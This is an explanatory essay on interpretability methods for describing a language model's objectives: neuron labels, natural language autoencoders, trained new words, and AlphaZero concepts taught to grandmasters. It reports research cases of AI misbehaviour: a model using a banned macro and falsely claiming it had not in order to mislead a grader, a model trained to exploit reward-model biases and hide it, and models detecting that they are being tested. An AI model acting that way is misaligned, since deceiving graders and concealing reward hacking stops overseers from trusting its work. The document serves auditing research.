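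A dictionary is more useful for describing a small change to a network. The "toxic persona", for instance, is a short name for much of what fine-tuning on bad advice changed in GPT-4o. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. But describing only the change leaves out everything the two versions share, which could include most of their objectives.

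### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many real neurons seemed to be like neuron 1. The best-known example, from a network that classifies images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that such cases misled the field. Cammarata blames flaws in older network designs and weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in an improved design with the same size and training data.

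Cammarata also examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. By a rough estimate, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

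According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in steps, with each new response growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably think they were unrelated. So a short label can explain a neuron's behaviour but still depend on knowing how the neuron developed.

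Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

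These findings may be compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs more compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a reader could understand individual neurons and still need a dictionary for the activations that carry information between layers.

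Descriptions of single neurons can also be fairly accurate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing the real values with these estimates prevented 73% of the avoidable damage from switching the neuron off.

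However, understanding each neuron doesn't make the network's behaviour short to describe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons controlled how a model performed on one grammar task. At ten words each, labels for these neurons would take about 1,000 words, while the grammar rule might fit in a sentence. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they considered, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, but this left 320 neurons active in each layer. Labels of the same length for those would take 3,200 words to describe one layer's work on one token.

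Larger models seem to need more active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

Some leading groups no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team now works more on monitoring models and finding the causes of particular bad behaviours. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

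### Training a network to write the description

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's activations in text without needing a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, in under 500 tokens. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the original activation from this text alone.

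If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and the reward for each text is the negative of the reconstructor's error. Text that leaves out something important about the activation should therefore get a lower reward.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about what the activation represents. In some early runs, the reconstructions improved while the text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by fine-tuning both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to read a passage and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from changing its style too much. The researchers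 acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. A text may describe an activation in familiar human terms partly because the verbaliser was fine-tuned on another model's guesses in those terms.

The method differs from an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and each question suggests what to look for. Rewording a question changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers.

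A natural language autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

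### How much of the activation the text captures

The researchers measure fidelity by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the squared distance from the average is 0.50 and the squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after fine-tuning on the summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning.

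An activation of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 64,000 bits, while a 500-token text describing it takes about 5,000. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model condense the texts further, to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

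But the text may capture much of the activation just by describing what the model has read. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The autoencoder they compared it with, which read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens, reached about 0.8. A reader who already has the conversation should credit the text only with the difference, which is about 44% of the variance that the last 12 tokens leave unexplained.

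A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a more useful text. Bazzani and Mossing used the texts to identify when a book was written and which technique a model had used to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy improved early in training and later declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser had replaced this information with details that were more useful for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did better on four of five tests.

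### Right theme, wrong details

The texts often contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

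Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows why a good reconstruction score doesn't rule out false claims in the text. Denamganaï used a released autoencoder's own reconstructor to score each activation's text against texts written for other conversations. The right text scored better in all 320 comparisons, but it scored better than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

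The gap arises because training never requires a text to rule out a similar but false one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point philosophically in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation even if it misdescribes what the activation does. A single wrong claim can matter a great deal when the text describes a learned objective. For example, "the model wants to fix the bug" and "the model wants to appear to have fixed the bug" describe different objectives but differ by only a few words. The false claims in Denamganaï's experiment were about the conversation, which anyone can check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the texts describe a model's intentions.

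Researchers have had some success in reducing false claims. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones briefly at the end of training, which made the texts substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors mainly by producing vague texts. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead used each text to predict the whole range of activations that would fit it. This slowed the growth of false claims during training without making the texts less informative.

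### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

A stronger test of a description is to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward for even numbers did appear in the verbaliser's texts.

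The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for the last character of the formula. They had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited text into activations, and subtracted one from the other to get a difference Δ. They averaged this over five versions of the text and added it to the model's activation at that one token:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when the researchers added a random vector. The edit didn't contain the word "odd" or any number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward and not just made certain answers more likely.

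An earlier edit was open to that objection. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", changing the rabbit in the text to a mouse made it use "mouse" or "house" instead, though only about half the time. The edited text already contained the word "mouse".

The odd-number result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt changed how often the model gave even numbers in the first place, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that a text can identify something that influences a choice in one situation, but not whether the model seeks reward in general.

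The texts have also mentioned graders in less artificial cases. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. The texts described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model hadn't written anything about misleading one.

Such texts could help auditors judge whether behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the texts indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark as tests, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making tests more realistic lowered these rates or left them unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the percentages are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model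 believes it is being tested.

### The idea behind 47 habits

The most direct evidence about objectives comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues built in 2025. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented research paper, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. According to this paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

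Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate this model. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the model contained the information that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

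The sparse autoencoder had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that unites them. The texts sometimes included that idea. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, they might describe this as one of the "known reward model biases", and some mentioned the Oxford study. Using the texts didn't help agents find more of the individual habits. But "it exploits reward models' biases" is far shorter than a list of all 47 habits, and it could lead a reader to check the five biases that the second stage of training had left out. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had failed to report this general aim for a similar model.

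The agents still failed more than four times out of five. The answer was easier to find by searching the documents from the first stage of training, where a query like "reward model" brought up the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could search only those documents did well, and the texts didn't improve their results. The texts are more valuable when no such document exists or an auditor can't access it.

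The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder used activations from just before the middle of the network. Others used a layer two-thirds of the way through, and their texts often mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. An auditor who had used only the later layer might have listed the biases accurately but missed the five-word description.

### One token at one layer

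Each text describes a single token's activation, usually at a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of these models, the texts revealed the word more reliably when the verbaliser received activations from an early layer, even though it had learned to describe a later one. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once also made it better at detecting these six models' secret words.

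A full record would also be very long. The method can produce up to 500 tokens of text for each token of conversation, so describing a 10,000-token conversation could take 5 million tokens, or 50 million bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for conversations beyond about that length. A natural language autoencoder produces something like the thought log that Chalmers wants, but the log contains the errors described above, and someone still has to find a general statement that covers its entries. Averaging the activations over many tokens reduces the number of texts, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it makes brief signals, such as a secret word, harder to detect.

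### Predicting what the model would do

The FVE measures how well a text reproduces an activation, but a text with a high FVE can still miss what controls the model's behaviour. Suppose one direction accounts for only 1% of the variance in a model's activations but determines whether the model refuses a request. A text that omits this direction could reach an FVE of 0.8 and be useless for predicting refusals. A text with a low FVE could still predict every refusal if it captured this direction.

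Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how well predictors could tell whether a certain feature of a prompt was driving a model's behaviour. They checked the predictions by editing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. A predictor that could read natural language autoencoder texts did no better than one that had only the transcript, and two other tools that read activations didn't help either. The texts usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but for claims that turned out to be correct, they explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

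Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tried to explain wrong answers. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, the mark might have caused the error, or the model might have made the same mistake without it. After the first 100 steps of training, neither further training nor a better autoencoder made the texts more informative about which explanation was right. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

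The kind of model probably matters, since these results are otherwise hard to reconcile with the success in the auditing test. Karvonen and colleagues note that similar tools clearly helped with models that researchers had fine-tuned to have one narrow, unusual behaviour. Such a behaviour stands out from everything else the model does, while ordinary behaviour may have many weak causes.

The model in the auditing test was also unusually easy to describe, because its objective came from English documents that its developers had used to teach it about reward-model biases. The verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so it already had the phrase that the agents needed. A model that had learned the same 47 habits from reward alone might have had no such phrase for a verbaliser to produce.

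## What if a network's concepts have no words?

A tool that translates activations into text can use only existing words, so it may misdescribe a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect this problem to be common. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect that even concepts that seem shared would prove different on close inspection. They therefore want researchers to coin new words, or *neologisms*, for machines' concepts, much as chess players have "fork" and "pin" for recurring patterns.

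A new word also discourages people from assuming they already know what it means. Researchers found a neuron whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept of sentiment probably differs from the human one.

They concede that existing words might be able to describe any concept, but the description could be long and awkward to use. Suppose a concept takes 50 words to paraphrase, or 500 bits at the rate used earlier, and teaching someone a new word for it takes 2,000 words, or 20,000 bits. Each use of the new word then takes 10 bits, so coining it saves bits overall after 41 uses. A new word would be worthwhile for a concept that affects much of what a network does, but not for one that matters in a single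 situation.

### Training a new word

Before a language model processes a word, it converts the word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the model's vocabulary and use it in ordinary prompts. They then adjust the word's embedding so that the model is more likely to give responses that show a certain concept and less likely to give ones that don't. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

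Researchers trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words". In their test, one of Google's Gemma models never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

Another new word stood for diversity. The researchers tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance on average of finding the right number, even in 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

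Length and diversity already have English names, so these experiments show only that a trained word can control a model better than an existing one. A third word, for responses that are good by Gemma's own scoring, was closer to a machine concept. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused, replying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. The new word helped the researchers notice this preference, which they could then state in plain English.

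### When models explain the new words

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant. The model had seen only examples of each word's effect, with no definitions. They asked it for synonyms and also gave it twelve questions about each word, and another model condensed the answers into a longer description. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

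The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%). The averages cover all seven concepts in the study.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
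| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a short text worked nearly as well as the trained word. But a text that works on the model can still mislead a person. For example, the description for wrong answers was an instruction of about 70 words to use random words, unfinished sentences and misspellings. It left out that the answers should be incorrect, so a person reading it would expect gibberish.

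One of the stranger synonyms was "lack", which Gemma suggested for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. If a model described its own objective with such a word, the description could be accurate for another model but useless to a human reader.

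### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The concepts in these experiments came from people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games, and plays better than any person.

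When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations that separates the continuation it chose from worse ones. They looked for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the worse continuation. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most of those values at zero. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in training.

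The researchers then checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped the earlier version in positions it hadn't seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To select novel concepts, the researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a few players might still understand it.

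Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
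| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. With so few players and puzzles, Schut and colleagues consider this a proof of concept. The players may simply have learned to look for less natural moves. Since all four studied AlphaZero's solutions to the concept puzzles, the experiment can't show how much they would have improved by studying other difficult positions.

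Even the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it elsewhere first, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near its own king. "A quiet move that prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice" describes both, but a player couldn't work out from it which quiet move to make. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Yet one grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

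Examples can convey a concept compactly even when no words exist for it. A chess position takes roughly 150 bits to record and a ten-move continuation about 50, so four solved puzzles take about 800 bits, as much information as 80 words. But the puzzles are a short description only for an expert, because a beginner could learn almost nothing from them.

These concepts are about how AlphaZero wins, and "it plays to win" still describes its objective. The study would be more relevant to objectives if a network *valued* something that people could recognise only after seeing examples.

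### Do different learners form the same concepts?

AlphaZero also provides evidence that machines' concepts are often familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although nothing in its training encouraged it to resemble human players.

The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world contains useful summaries that many kinds of minds and machines will converge on. If he is right, a network's important concepts will usually have human names already or be easy for people to learn.

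*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a long series of flips of a biased coin. Split the flips into two halves, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the coin's bias. The bias meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Given Λ, the halves are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
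- Either half is enough to work out Λ.

Alice thinks in terms of the bias. Bob uses other internal variables, which also make the two halves independent. If Bob's variables did not determine the bias, the first half would reveal it and so help to predict the second, and the halves would not be independent. Bob's variables must therefore determine the bias, and Alice's concept translates into his. *Natural Latents* shows that the conditions are both sufficient and necessary for this guarantee.

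The result applies less to objectives than to predictions. A network may need the ordinary concept of kindness to predict people well, but its objective could still be kindness with an arbitrary exception that doesn't help it predict anything. The agents would still have to find out which words refer to which concepts.

Critics doubt that the world alone leads different systems to form similar concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the systems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, comparing shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because they faced similar pressures, and different learners may likewise form similar concepts until their design or training changes. *An Ontology of Representations* adds that current AI systems learn about the world as human instruments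 and theories present it, so systems trained on other kinds of data may not share people's concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for coining new words, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, which is hard to explain with any human concept.

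The most direct tests of convergence compare networks with one another. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from 2024, holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making networks larger can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that arise by chance when the data are shuffled, most of the convergence in the networks' overall geometry disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items close together, even when one processed images and the other text, but the distances between those items varied from network to network.

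*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found somewhat broader agreement. A network of relations spanning the whole dataset also survived the correction, and the agreement generally grew with the models' capacity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that such findings differ because they use stricter or looser standards of agreement. The claim that networks share one representation requires a strict standard, but the evidence for it uses a loose one, overlap between neighbours.

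Agreement about neighbours makes concepts easier to label, because a label that fits one item will often fit the items near it. But it doesn't show that two networks draw the same boundary around a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that similar internal structures don't establish that two networks represent the same thing. This is the frog's problem again, since two networks could have matching structures even if one represents flies and the other represents small black dots. Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks, many of which learned from human data, so it only indirectly supports a match between networks and people.

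### Can anyone write down the rules of kindness?

An older dispute in ethics concerns concepts that people do share and have names for. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) treats kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. A kind person usually avoids upsetting others, but sometimes has to recognise that one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. McDowell argues that nobody could reduce this judgement to rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them.

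People still learn to be kind from a few examples and some discussion. McDowell thinks that any explanation of how to live includes an implicit "and so on", which depends on a hearer who "has cottoned on". He argues that even arithmetic relies on this. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sure of still following the same rule. The earlier answers didn't rule this out. McDowell isn't worried that real pupils will do this, because people share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

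Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith responded to such views in their 2000 chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which describes how moral judgements change as we learn more facts. Breaking a promise seems wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Tsu (2012), a critic, sets out their main argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn a concept from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. The best explanation, according to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, is that the cases share a pattern that learners pick up. The pattern may be enormously complex and may consist of alternatives. Games, for instance, might all have at least one of several features, with no single feature common to them all.

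Tsu replies that people could learn a concept without finding anything common to every case. They might compare new cases with typical ones, which would explain why they recognise robins as birds faster than they do penguins. They might also learn defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't". And if the pattern is enormously complex, Jackson and his co-authors need to explain how anyone learns it.

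It is easier to settle whether a pattern exists in a trained network's responses, because the weights determine how the network responds to every case, whether it compares cases or applies defaults. Jackson and his co-authors are therefore right about networks, at least in a broad sense of "pattern". But the weights may take billions of bits to state, so McDowell could also be right that no short set of rules reproduces the pattern.

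### A long rule with a short name

Saying that a concept has no short rule is different from saying that it has no short name, because a rule has to work for someone who lacks the concept, while a name only has to remind someone who already has it.

| Concept | Short rule | Short name |
|---|---|---|
| Even number | Divisible by 2 | "Even" |
| Jade | Either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite | "Jade" |
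| Kindness | Probably none | "Kind" |
| AlphaZero's quiet moves before a sacrifice | None known | None yet |

McDowell's argument is about rules, so it doesn't count against describing a network as kind. Suppose the full rule for a network's kindness takes a million bits and predicts every choice. "It is kind" takes 30 bits. Suppose also that a reader who has the concept can use this description to predict 98% of yes/no choices, where yes and no are equally common. Correcting the reader's mistakes then takes about 0.141 bits per choice, so the three words plus the corrections are shorter than the full rule for up to about 7 million choices.

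The lack of a name is also less serious than it looks. People could name AlphaZero's concept, and the grandmasters who had learned it could use the name. The name would mean nothing to everyone else until they had studied the examples, and even examples may not be enough. Tsu describes an elderly man who dances in colourful costume for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a visitor could watch many such performances without seeing why they count as filial piety.

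It is harder to tell whether a reader's concept matches the network's. People who learn a rule from examples rarely depart from it like the pupil who suddenly continues with 1,004. But networks don't share human nature, and the evidence for convergence doesn't yet show that their concepts have the same boundaries as ours. As in the grandmaster study, an auditor could show people some of a network's choices and ask them to predict new ones, especially where slightly different versions of the concept would lead to different choices. If their predictions became accurate, they would have learned something about the network's concept, even if none of them could define it.
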